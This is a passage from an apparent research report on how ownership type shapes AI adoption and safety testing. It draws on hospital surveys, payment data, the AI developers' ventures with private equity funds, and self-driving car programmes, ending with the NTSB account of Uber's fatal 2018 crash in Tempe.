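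Everson and colleagues used the 2024 technology survey to study language models built into patient records. The table combines their results with those of Chang and colleagues. The for-profit column includes hospitals owned by private equity, because neither team separated them.

| Share of hospitals in 2024 | Nonprofit | For-profit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 80% | 69% | 44% |
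| Used a language model in patient records | 41.1% | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Planned to use one within a year | 20.8% | 51.4% | 19.6% |

In mid-2024, for-profit hospitals were far behind with language models, but more than half expected to have one within a year. By 2025 they had apparently caught up. Richwine and colleagues found that, other things equal, for-profit hospitals were about as likely as government hospitals to use generative AI, with an estimated difference of less than one percentage point. Nonprofits were 5 points ahead of government hospitals. Use of language models inside patient records had roughly doubled across all owners in the meantime, from 31.5 to 61 per cent.

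Among hospitals with any AI, for-profits also reported 4.3 fewer uses than comparable government hospitals, a large gap given the overall average of 9.4. For-profit hospitals seem to have installed a few tools across their chains, while nonprofit and government hospitals used AI for more tasks.

Hospitals with different types of owners also use AI for different purposes. According to Huang and colleagues, for-profit hospitals were 26 percentage points more likely than comparable government hospitals to use machine learning for scheduling, but less likely to use it to recommend treatments, monitor patients' health or identify discharged patients at high risk. Nonprofits were more likely than government hospitals to use it to predict risks to patients. Huang and colleagues link the for-profit pattern to staff shortages and high turnover among nurses, which make automated scheduling attractive.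 Since a scheduling error usually does less harm than a mistaken treatment recommendation, this is slight evidence that for-profit owners were not taking greater clinical risks with AI than other owners.

Records software explains part of the difference between owners. In 2024, 90 per cent of hospitals that bought their records system from the market leader, Epic, used predictive AI, compared with 50 per cent of hospitals with other suppliers. Among Epic's customers, 48.8 per cent had a language model, compared with about 15 per cent of its two largest competitors' customers. Chang and colleagues found that 89 per cent of nonprofits with predictive AI got models from their records supplier, but only 25 per cent of for-profits did. When a supplier adds AI to software that a hospital already has, the hospital can adopt it with little effort or money, whoever owns the hospital.

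Huang and colleagues found that, after adjustment, belonging to a chain raised a hospital's chance of using machine learning by 26.8 percentage points. Chain membership can reverse a comparison between owners. In the raw figures, 69.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals used machine learning, compared with 51.4 per cent of government hospitals. After adjustment, for-profit hospitals were 8.5 points less likely to use it.

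An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 90 per cent of for-profit hospitals but only 20 per cent of government hospitals belong to chains. Within chains, 75 per cent of for-profits and 85 per cent of government hospitals use AI. Outside chains, 30 and 40 per cent do. For-profits are 10 points behind in both groups, yet they lead overall by 70.5 per cent to 49 because more of them belong to chains, where AI use is more common.

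If a fund buys an independent hospital, adds it to a chain and gives it the chain's AI software, the raw figure is closer to the truth, because adjusting for chain membership would remove the new owner's effect on adoption. If the hospital already belonged to a chain and the fund bought the whole chain, the adjusted figure is better.

Even in the adjusted studies, a few large chains could be driving the for-profit results, because adjusting for whether a hospital belongs to a chain does not account for the choices of a particular chain. Everson and colleagues adjusted for chain membership, records supplier, and hospitals' experience with predictive AI. Among hospitals that had a language model or planned one within a year, for-profits were still 23.6 percentage points less likely than nonprofits to have it already. A single chain that had scheduled its launch for 2025 could account for much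 of that gap.

In the technology survey, a few chains' head offices may have caused a large shift in the for-profit figures. Among for-profit hospitals that used predictive AI, the share with models built in-house fell from 83 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2024, while the share among nonprofits barely changed, from 53 to 54 per cent. Scores of hospitals are unlikely to have independently abandoned their own models in the same year, but one or two head offices could have done so across their chains, or could have answered the question differently. Chang and colleagues also attribute part of the large changes in where hospitals get their models to chain-wide decisions.

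The very low for-profit figure in Friebel and colleagues' study is weak evidence about the profit motive because it is based on nine adopters, uses a strict definition of adoption and covers a quarter of the hospitals. It also doesn't account for the two traits that best predict adoption.

### Testing the models

Local testing is the closest proxy for what hospitals spend on AI safety. The technology survey asks what share of a hospital's predictive models have been tested on data from that hospital or its chain. One test checks for accuracy and another for bias, for instance by comparing false alarm rates among patients of different races. Since 2024 the survey has also asked about monitoring after a model goes into use.

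Huang and colleagues found overall rates for 2024 of 70.7 per cent for accuracy and 56.9 per cent for bias, but figures from Chang and colleagues show wide differences between owners.

| Share of adopters testing most or all models | Nonprofit | For-profit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, 2023 | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| For accuracy, 2024 | 72% | 83% | 53% |
| For bias, 2023 | 38% | 85% | 35% |
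| For bias, 2024 | 55% | 83% | 43% |
| After introduction, 2024 | 56% | 81% | 48% |

For-profit hospitals reported the most testing in every row. Glaeser and Shleifer's theory suggests the opposite, because the owner of a for-profit hospital can keep the money saved by skipping a test that patients never see. If the hospitals' answers are accurate, the theory fails in one of the few places where anyone has measured safety work by owner.

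The for-profit answers look odd, though. Most hospitals find it easier to test for accuracy than for bias, and in 2023 nonprofits were 22 points more likely to test for accuracy. For-profit hospitals reported exactly the same rate for both in each year, as they would if a few head offices had answered "all models" to every question on behalf of all their hospitals. Only 222 for-profit hospitals answered the survey's AI questions in 2024, and about 150 of them used predictive AI, so a chain that owned 50 of those 150 would supply a third of the for-profit result.

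A chain can also test a model once, on pooled data, and every hospital in it can then truthfully report that the model was tested. This costs much less per hospital than separate tests, so a high rate of testing does not necessarily mean high spending. A chain with 50 hospitals also has far more cases of a rare complication than any one of them, so it can detect errors that a single hospital would miss. But a pooled test could hide a model's poor performance at one hospital whose patients are older or whose nurses record symptoms differently.

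For-profit hospitals also have fewer models to test. A hospital that tests all three of its models counts as testing "all", while one that tests five of its twelve does not, although it has tested more models. The type of model could matter too, because a hospital that builds its own has to try it on local data during development, while one that uses a feature from its records supplier can rely on the supplier's tests. In 2023, for-profit hospitals were far more likely than nonprofits to build their own models.

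Chain membership also makes a large difference. In 2024, 76 per cent of chain hospitals tested most or all models for accuracy, compared with 41 per cent of independents. That 35-point gap is much wider than the 11-point gap between for-profits and nonprofits. For bias testing and monitoring, the gap between chains and independents was about the same size as the gap between for-profits and nonprofits that year. Size and expertise may therefore matter as much as the profit motive. A small government hospital may have nobody on staff who can run such tests, even if its managers want them.

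In 2024, 15 per cent of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy and 21 per cent did not know whether it had tested them for bias, although the survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. Two-thirds of hospitals said that a dedicated committee was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Chang and colleagues did not report that figure by owner, so it cannot show whether for-profit hospitals' test results go to anyone with the power to withdraw a model.

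Careful hospitals may wait longer to adopt language models. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals running all three kinds of test on most of their models were 12 percentage points less likely than those running just one kind to already have a language model rather than be planning one. For-profit hospitals fit this pattern. They reported much testing and adopted language models late. But testing cannot be the main reason for their delay, because the 23.6-point gap remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

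It is not known whether private equity hospitals test AI as much as other for-profit hospitals do. Friebel and colleagues had the ownership records but used the main survey, which covered adoption and obstacles. The technology survey covers testing but only distinguishes for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals. Linking the buyout database to the technology survey would show this, at least for the hospitals that responded.

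### Payment records of other firms

Outside hospitals, the largest source of data on AI adoption by type of owner is Ramp, an American company that provides corporate payment cards and bill-payment software and can see which AI products its customers buy. Accordion, a consultancy that sells finance and AI services to private equity funds and their companies, used Ramp's records in its report *AI in PE*. The report found that 77.4 per cent of venture-backed firms paid for AI models, platforms or tools, compared with 58.8 per cent of firms backed by private equity and 40.8 per cent of all others.

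By March 2026 the figures had risen to 80, 64 and 45 per cent, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes there that the type of investor predicts AI adoption better than anything else in the data, including industry, and that the pattern holds in every industry Ramp tracks. Among venture-backed firms, 77 per cent of construction companies and 67 per cent of food companies paid for AI. So venture-backed firms do not lead only because venture funds invest in software companies.

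Kharazian attributes part of the gap to selection, since few venture funds would now back a founder who did not use AI. He thinks the funds also spread AI among their companies through instructions from the top, portfolio-wide discounts and a general expectation that companies will use the latest tools. In his view, private equity funds do the same, but less strongly because they know less about technology. The data cannot show how much each mechanism contributes. Ramp's figures are raw shares within each industry, and firms in the same industry can still differ in age, size and ambition.

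The ranking is different for the amount firms spend. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026) shows that the median venture-backed firm spent $76.29 per employee on AI in July 2026, compared with $7.38 for firms backed by private equity and $8.00 for the rest. Private equity therefore seems to make a firm more likely to buy some AI without making it spend more per employee.

Company size probably explains much of this difference. Small firms on Ramp spent $22.79 per employee, while those with 100 or more employees spent $3.39. Buyout funds rarely buy very small firms. At the median rate, a venture-backed firm with 20 employees would pay about $1,500 a month, and a fund-owned company with 500 employees would pay about $3,700. The fund-owned company spends less per employee either because its employees use far less AI or because they use it through software that isn't recorded as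 AI.

The venture figure also combines spending on AI for staff with spending on AI for products. Ramp counts staff subscriptions, but also what firms pay for rented AI chips and for access to AI models through programming interfaces. A start-up that sells a chatbot has to pay a model developer every time a customer uses it, so its AI bill is a cost of the product and a poor measure of how quickly its own employees took up AI. Venture funds back many firms of this kind, so part of the tenfold gap may reflect what the firms sell.

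Ramp's roughly 70,000 customers are not typical American businesses, because a company that has moved its payments to a young software firm has already shown some appetite for new technology. In July, 55.7 per cent of them paid for AI, while a Census Bureau survey put AI use among American businesses at 21.6 per cent. Ramp argues that payments are more reliable than survey answers, and that academic surveys have produced estimates between 40 and 85 per cent. This bias in Ramp's customer base could affect the comparison between owners if, for instance, funds put their most modern companies on Ramp while family firms of every kind join on their own. Ramp also changed its method in June 2026, as it explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), so the July figures are not strictly comparable with those Accordion used.

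Payment records count a firm as an adopter whether it has one employee with a $20 plan or has bought a company-wide system. They also miss free tools, systems that a firm builds itself and AI features inside other software, as JPMorganChase notes about its own data on small businesses. They may miss more of these AI features at companies owned by private equity funds, which Accordion describes as having older systems and established finance departments, because the suppliers of those systems have begun to add AI. Ramp found that 14 per cent of traditional software suppliers had charged for an AI feature in the past year, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Above all, payment records measure only the speed of adoption, not caution, because they do not show whether the firm tested the tool, what it lets the tool decide or whether anyone checks the results.

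In Accordion's 2025 figures, AI adoption among companies owned by private equity varied widely by industry, at 76 per cent in technology, media and telecommunications and 39 per cent in retail and consumer goods. The largest relative rises were in manufacturing, from 27 to 52 per cent within a year, and in health care and life sciences, from 23 to 48 per cent. A fund that owns mostly retailers will therefore look slow next to one that buys software firms, even if both push adoption equally hard.

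Accordion also surveyed 200 private equity sponsors and 200 finance chiefs of companies that such funds own. Of the sponsors, 98 per cent had told their finance chiefs to make AI a priority. Of the finance chiefs, fewer than a third had put AI to any meaningful use, and 68 per cent did not know where to start or whom to ask. Accordion sells help with this problem, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Its result is still consistent with the payment data, because a company can pay for some AI while its finance department hardly uses any.

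The finding suggests that concentrated control does not always bring speed. A buyout fund can appoint the board, replace the chief executive and order the adoption of AI, but the order may have little effect if the company's data are poorly organized. Accordion's *Private equity-backed firms trail venture rivals on AI* (2026) attributes the lag to incompatible systems, inconsistent definitions and weak control over data. A finance chief who does not know where to start may be careful or may quickly buy something to satisfy the fund, and the survey did not distinguish between the two.

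### What executives report

Surveys of executives can show how owners affect a company's priorities, even when they show little about its software. In 2026, the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange surveyed 260 chief executives of listed companies and 51 of companies owned by private equity funds. Oliver Wyman's *The private equity agenda in the age of AI* reports that 49 per cent of the private equity group named falling behind competitors on AI as one of their three greatest threats, compared with 22 per cent of the listed group.

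The 27-point gap is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample, since the margin of error would be about 15 points either way if the executives were a random sample. Oliver Wyman attributes the worry to the hold period, because a company that must be ready for sale in about five years cannot risk looking outdated to buyers. This supports the prediction that private equity owners hurry when AI will count at resale, although chief executives who are worried may not have deployed any AI.

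The survey's other differences are less certain. Deploying technology and AI was among the top three ways to raise shareholder value for 49 per cent of the private equity group and 35 per cent of the listed group, a difference about as large as the margin of error. In the private equity group, 29 per cent said their boards had become more involved in AI strategy and oversight, compared with 22 per cent of the listed group. For risk, compliance and crisis management, the figures were 29 and 38 per cent. Chance could easily produce these board differences between groups of 51 and 260.

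Those questions are also poor measures of caution. They cover where boards have increased their involvement most, so a board that already watched AI closely would have no increase to report. The phrase "AI strategy and oversight" could describe a board that demands a faster launch or one that asks for test results. The answers lean toward more attention to strategy and less to compliance, as Strömberg and Thomann's evidence on buyout boards would suggest, but they are too few and too vague to confirm that pattern.

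The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton found that only 9 per cent of private equity leaders were very confident of passing an audit of their AI governance, compared with 22 per cent across industries. AI governance means the rules, records and responsibilities by which an organisation controls its AI. Low confidence could be a sign of weak controls, which would fit with owners pushing for AI before their companies are ready. However, confidence is a poor guide to performance. Leaders who have recently had their AI systems reviewed may know of more defects than those who have never looked, and private equity leaders may have been thinking of their funds' own offices as much as the companies they own.

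These answers conflict with the hospital survey, in which for-profit owners reported more testing than anyone else. Part of the conflict may arise because the questions differ. A hospital's technology chief reports whether a test took place, whereas an executive asked about an audit has to consider whether the company could prove it to an outsider. A chain could have tested every model but lack the records to show it.

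### Following a company through a sale

These studies compare different companies under different owners, and none follows a company through a sale. The closest precedent is Agrawal and Tambe's study of buyouts that predate modern AI. It traced people's careers after a fund bought their employers and linked their career gains to new technology skills.

Ramp's monthly payment records would suit a study of how buyouts affect AI spending. A researcher who knew the date of each buyout could see whether spending jumped afterwards or had already been rising because the old managers were modernising. Ramp has linked its payment data to workforce records for 21,559 firms to study employment after firms adopt AI. It found that adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture backing than non-adopters, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading.

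For hospitals, researchers could link the yearly technology survey to the buyout database, which records when funds bought and sold. But many hospitals would lack survey answers from before or after a sale, because only about half respond in a given year. If 100 hospitals changed owner in 2024, and each had an independent 50% chance of responding each year, only about 25 would have answered in both 2023 and 2025. Those 25 might come from three or four deals, in which case the study would mostly measure the habits of those few buyers.

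The questions have also changed. The 2025 survey added AI that runs outside the patient record, so a hospital that already used such tools could appear to have adopted AI since the previous survey. Comparing hospitals that changed owner with hospitals that did not would correct for this if both groups used these outside tools to the same extent. But for-profit hospitals may well use more of them, since they rely less on models from their records suppliers. A careful study would therefore count only AI inside the patient record, which all three surveys covered. It would also look at testing as well as adoption, because an owner could speed up adoption while cutting back on testing.

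## The contracts between AI developers and private equity funds

Surveys and payment records show which companies bought AI, but not who gained from the purchase. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a company with private equity funds to install AI in other businesses, many of which the funds own. The terms of these ventures indicate what a fund earns if AI spreads quickly and what it loses if AI disappoints. They cannot show whether a fund acts on those incentives, for instance by overruling a manager who wants more testing. The partners announced the ventures without publishing the contracts, so most of the financial terms are known only from press reports.

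### Owners, customers and engineers

On 4 May, Anthropic (2026) announced its venture with the buyout firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. In July, Hellman & Friedman (2026) gave the venture's name as Ode with Anthropic, or Ode. Ode is a standalone company built around Fractional AI, a start-up it acquired in May. Fractional AI's founders now run Ode, which had about 160 people by August. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman had each pledged around $300 million of the $1.5 billion total. If every dollar buys the same kind of share, each of the three owns about a fifth and none controls Ode alone. But the announcements do not give the stakes, and Anthropic may have received extra shares for contributing its engineers and its name.

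It is clearer who controls OpenAI's venture. OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, often called DeployCo, on 11 May and said it would own a majority of the company and control it. DeployCo launched with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, which are investment firms, consultancies and firms that install business software. The buyout firm TPG leads the group, followed by Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. The consultancy Bain & Company, a separate firm from Bain Capital, also invested.

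Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that the partners valued the venture at $10 billion before the new investment. At that valuation, $4 billion buys about 29 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept super-voting shares, so it would stay in control even if its share of the profits shrank.

Both ventures send engineers to work inside the customer's business. At DeployCo, a project starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers then help choose a few tasks, and the engineers design, build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and tools. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of doctors' practices, where engineers would work with clinicians to build tools for paperwork,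 billing codes and insurers' approvals.

The funds supply many of the first customers. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners own or back more than 2,000 businesses. By November, Ode had several dozen clients, and about half were companies owned by its investors, including at least six of Blackstone's. Those figures come from The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, as summarized by Le Fil IA, an automated French news service, in *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026).

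A shortage of engineers limits how fast any owner can deploy AI. DeployCo began with about 150 people from Tomoro, an AI consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy. If all of them worked in teams of three, they could serve 50 businesses at a time, or one in 40 of the businesses its partners back.

### The guaranteed return

OpenAI attracted its investors with unusually safe terms. In March, during the talks, Private Equity Wire summarised a Reuters report that OpenAI was offering preferred equity with a minimum return of around 17.5 per cent, early access to new models and protection against losses. When the deal closed, The Next Web reported the minimum as 17.5 per cent a year for five years. Axios added that the investors' profits are capped, and noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither the minimum return nor the cap. The Next Web called the guarantee confirmed, but cited only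 another press report quoting Reuters.

None of these reports specifies simple or compound interest, but the total OpenAI owes depends on when it has to pay. If the investors receive everything after five years, $4 billion growing by 17.5 per cent a year becomes $9.0 billion. If OpenAI pays them $700 million every year and returns the $4 billion at the end, the total is $7.5 billion, and they still earn 17.5 per cent a year because they get some of the money earlier. A single payment of $7.5 billion after five years would be a return of only 13.4 per cent a year. The compound figure is therefore the better reading unless OpenAI makes yearly payments.

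Both totals assume that the investors hand over the $4 billion at the start, as OpenAI's announcement implies, but The Next Web describes the money as arriving over the five years. If it came in five equal instalments, one at the start of each year, it would grow to about $6.7 billion.

The table applies the $9.0 billion reading to three possible outcomes. It treats OpenAI as the owner of everything the investors do not own.

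| Value of DeployCo after five years | Investors' 29 per cent with no guarantee | Investors' return with the guarantee | Who bears the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $1.7 billion | $9.0 billion | OpenAI loses its whole stake and pays $3.0 billion more |
| $20 billion | $5.7 billion | $9.0 billion | OpenAI keeps $11.0 billion instead of $14.3 billion |
| $40 billion | $11.4 billion | $11.4 billion, or less if the cap is lower | Nobody, unless the cap applies, in which case OpenAI gains |

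OpenAI therefore carries nearly all the risk that deployment will disappoint. The investors would receive the same $9.0 billion whether DeployCo ended up worth nothing or $31 billion, more than twice its value at launch.

The first row assumes that OpenAI promised to cover any shortfall from its other money, as The Next Web reports. Preferred shares often carry just a first claim on the venture's own assets, in which case the investors would collect only $6 billion. Even OpenAI's promise would protect them only as far as OpenAI could pay, and if businesses in general gave up on AI, DeployCo and OpenAI would run short of money at the same time.

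Strömberg and Thomann's estimate of the cost of private equity puts 17.5 per cent in the range that buyout investors normally expect for taking large risks. OpenAI was apparently willing to pay that much to investors who take far less risk. One explanation is that it was paying for customers. *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*, a March Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis, cites people familiar with the talks who said that both developers wanted the funds because the funds control companies and influence their AI budgets. But OpenAI also raised $4 billion without giving up control, and the high return may simply have been the price of that.

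Anthropic reportedly offered the funds common equity without these protections. If the final terms match that offer, Blackstone could lose its entire $300 million in Ode or make many times that sum.

### Whether a fund gains from use or from results

Critics such as the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, say that funds will push tools they have invested in and use them to cut jobs. The Next Web similarly describes the funds' companies as a "captive" customer base. According to the Reuters report, the funds would also get board seats at OpenAI's venture and influence over how their companies deploy its technology.

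The guarantee makes this less likely at DeployCo. While the venture is worth less than $31 billion, an extra sale to a portfolio company doesn't increase the fund's return on its investment. But if a failed installation cuts a portfolio company's yearly profit by $5 million, and buyers pay ten times profit for such companies, the fund loses $50 million at resale. OpenAI has a stronger reason to want wide use, because it keeps most of what DeployCo earns beyond the guaranteed sum and collects fees whenever a customer runs its models.

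The critics' argument fits Ode better, because its investors gain from every increase in its value. Suppose that Blackstone owns a fifth of Ode and all of a company that pays Ode $3 million for a useless project. If Ode made $600,000 on the project and were valued at ten times its profits, Blackstone's stake would rise by $1.2 million, less than the fee. If Ode were valued at ten times its revenue, as investors sometimes value fast-growing firms, the stake would rise by $6 million, twice the fee. The gain would last only until potential buyers of Ode noticed that its customers did not come back.

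One Blackstone fund could also hold the stake in Ode while another owned the customer. The outside investors in the second fund would then pay for the useless project, while those in the first received the gain.

For Blackstone as a whole, however, success at one large customer could be worth more than the entire venture. Blackstone owns Chamberlain Group, a maker of garage-door openers, where Ode engineers work in three-person teams on a home-security business that includes cameras able to recognise familiar faces. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes that Chamberlain now expects this business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, having expected at most $160 million before Ode arrived. If the extra $340 million earned a 20 per cent margin and buyers paid ten times profit, Chamberlain would be worth $680 million more, over twice what Blackstone pledged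 to Ode. Chamberlain has a reason to be optimistic in its forecast, but the potential gain shows why a fund would want the AI to work.

A fund can also push its companies to use AI without owning a stake in a supplier. Vista, a software investor that neither venture named as a partner, requires each of its more than 85 companies to submit generative AI goals and measured benefits every year, according to Bain & Company's *Global Private Equity Report*. Some funds have little reason to favour one developer. Goldman Sachs backs both ventures, and TPG's chief executive told analysts that his firm holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Webull reports. In March, Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) described exclusivity requirements as unlikely in either deal.

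### Fixed fees and bonuses

Most of Ode's customers pay a fixed fee to have a tool built and launched. They own the software afterwards and can resell it without owing Ode anything. Fewer than one in ten pay a performance bonus, though Ode wants more of them to.

With a fixed fee, Ode earns the same whether the tool works well or badly, apart from the effect on its reputation. Ode also earns no more if the customer uses the tool heavily, although Anthropic does if the tool runs on Anthropic's models.

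Customers benefit from owning the software, and some companies have refused to work with Anthropic's own engineers because Anthropic wanted to keep what the engineers built and license it out. But the owner also has to keep the tool safe. When it announced the venture, Anthropic said that Claude's abilities change monthly or even weekly, so a tool that passed its tests in May may behave differently on a newer model in November. Ode promises long-term support, but the tool's safety depends heavily on whether customers pay for it.

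Bonuses strengthen Ode's interest only in the results that the contract measures. Ode usually ties these bonuses to a division's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), the profit figure on which buyers commonly base the price of a company. A given rise in EBITDA earns Ode the same bonus whether the division sells more or employs fewer people. If an AI tool lets a division cut 30 jobs that cost $80,000 each, EBITDA rises by $2.4 million, and a bonus of a fifth of that would pay Ode $480,000. If the remaining staff then miss more of the tool's mistakes, the bonus falls only if those mistakes cost the division money before the measurement period ends. The calculation leaves out effects on people outside the division, such as neighbours who appear on a Chamberlain camera or investors who rely on accounts that an AI agent helped to audit.

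EBITDA also leaves out some safety spending but not all of it. American accounting rules let a company record much of the cost of building and testing its own software as an asset and write it off through amortisation, which EBITDA excludes. The wages of people who are trained to use the system, or who maintain it after launch, are deducted in full. A manager with an EBITDA target can therefore pay for tests before launch with little effect on EBITDA, but has a reason to underspend on maintaining the system afterwards.

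The consultancy BCG (2025) argues that such targets slow AI deployment because they conflict with the heavy spending that a real overhaul needs, and because a hold period of about five years may end before the investment pays off. The accounting rules reduce the first problem for custom software, but not for subscriptions or retraining. The limited hold period also affects what gets built, since a fund nearing a sale would choose small projects with quick returns.

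Bonuses are hard to set up because the two sides must agree on a baseline and a way to measure gains. Ode negotiates these terms after signing, once an exploratory phase has produced some data. *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) argues that the choice of fee depends on what the customer can observe, and that AI agents make outcomes easier to observe because they continuously record their own performance. These records could also reveal errors if the contract gave anyone a reason to look for them.

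Some of Ode's leaders proposed investing directly in their customers, but Blackstone's staff rejected the idea in favour of performance bonuses. Yet every Blackstone company that uses Ode pays a fixed fee. The projects may be too new for bonuses, or Blackstone may expect large gains and prefer not to share them. Hyde, a competitor, already ties nearly half its contract revenue to results such as car-sales targets, so bonuses can work where results are easy to count.

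### Skills that mid-sized firms lack

The backers base their case on a shortage of skilled staff. Anthropic says community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems could gain from AI but lack the staff to build and run it. Blackstone's president called the shortage of skilled installers one of the main bottlenecks to adoption. Both companies are selling a service, as is Accordion, whose survey of finance chiefs also suggests a skills shortage.

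A skilled team may also make a hurried deployment safer. An owner who has ordered a company to use AI will probably get something installed with or without such a team, and engineers who have deployed AI before should make fewer mistakes than a finance department buying its first AI tool.

Anthropic also plans to turn its projects into "templates" that it can copy from one firm to the next, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*. This would spread hidden faults as easily as good practice. Like a hospital chain that runs one tool at many sites, Ode could spot a flaw too rare for any single customer to notice, if its contracts let it see errors at every customer. Customers that own their tools outright may have no duty to report errors.

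### Results by late 2026

The few published results are favourable. LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, paid Ode a fixed fee in the low millions of dollars for an agent that cut the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent and has begun selling it to other companies, which may have no contract with Ode. In August, Ode's engineers were still mapping auditors' work at the accounting firms Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly for future AI agents. Millward (2026) reports in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* that Ode bought Casper Studios, another AI services firm, that month.

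There is less evidence about DeployCo. OpenAI's launch announcement listed Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and Supercell as customers, but all three were Tomoro's customers before the deal, so their projects don't show what private equity owners do.

None of these accounts mentions layoffs. Companies choose which projects to publicise, and an owner who cuts jobs after installing AI seldom names the supplier. Parekh cites a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which 20 per cent of chief executives expected AI to cause significant job cuts, down from 46 per cent in January 2025, and describes a sales pitch that has shifted towards new revenue. The survey covered chief executives of every kind of company, and their expectations may differ from what a fund later asks of them. In Agrawal and Tambe's study of earlier buyouts, workers' gains appeared only among those who stayed for more than a year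 after the deal. Because the current projects are only months old, effects on jobs at Ode's first customers may not be measurable until late 2027.

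## Self-driving cars under different owners

Several companies with very different owners have put the same kind of AI on public roads, where strangers bear much of the risk. Each company both develops the software and runs the cars. Outsiders can count some of the failures because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies since 2021 to report crashes that involve automated driving.

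Four self-driving programmes allow a comparison. Uber ran one as a private company with venture investors. General Motors held a majority of Cruise, and Alphabet, Google's parent, controls Waymo. Tesla, a listed company led by its largest shareholder, Elon Musk, runs the fourth.

### Money, deadlines and the removal of drivers

Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015 and stayed private until May 2019. By its own count, its cars had driven two million miles under software control by late 2017, always with a person in the driver's seat. *The New York Times* reported in March 2018 that the unit was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of that year and to impress Uber's new chief executive. The goal came from inside the company, though a private company that hopes to go public has an obvious reason to show progress.

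An investor's deadline is easier to find at Cruise, a start-up that General Motors bought in 2016. In 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund, a large technology investor, agreed to put in $2.25 billion, with $900 million due at once and the other $1.35 billion when the cars were ready for commercial use. General Motors also planned to start a commercial service in 2019, a target Cruise missed, and told shareholders in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

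Cruise began testing without drivers in San Francisco in late 2020 and started charging for driverless rides in June 2022. By then General Motors had bought out SoftBank and supplied the $1.35 billion that SoftBank had conditionally promised. Cruise then grew much faster, from one million driverless miles in February 2023 to more than five million that autumn, by its own count. SoftBank's conditional payment therefore cannot explain the rapid expansion in 2023.

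Waymo began inside Google in 2009, and its parent company, now Alphabet, paid for everything until outside investors joined in 2020. Waymo has since raised much more from them, including $16 billion in early 2026, while Alphabet has kept control. It tested cars without drivers near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, eleven years after the work began. Waymo (2023) reported that its cars had driven their first million miles without a driver by early 2023. Cruise, which started four years after Waymo, reached a million driverless miles at about the same time.

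Waymo then expanded much faster. Its mileage by city adds up to 221 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the total passed 270 million by the end of June, an increase of about 50 million in three months. Its managers had set a target of one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026.

Tesla pays for its programme out of its own funds, and Musk set its deadlines. He said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started to remove those employees in January 2026.

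Tesla's shareholders also endorsed a target in November 2025, when they approved a pay plan that rewards Musk partly for putting one million robotaxis into commercial service. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated the fleet at about 1,000 in October 2026. Of the targets in these four programmes, this one has the most direct backing from owners.

### The death in Tempe

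On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the federal government, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report describes the engineering failures that preceded the crash.

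The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. The engineers also had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was coming. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking so that the car wouldn't stop for false alarms. They had also set it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's.

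That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber's managers had weakened this last protection. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, and told investigators that this let it run more test cars. This is the clearest exchange of safety for speed in this account. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras facing the operators, though Uber's self-driving unit had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The unit had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, with no experience in that work.

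The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber had filed no application to test in Arizona, and the NTSB also criticised the state for not requiring one from companies that tested with a person on board.

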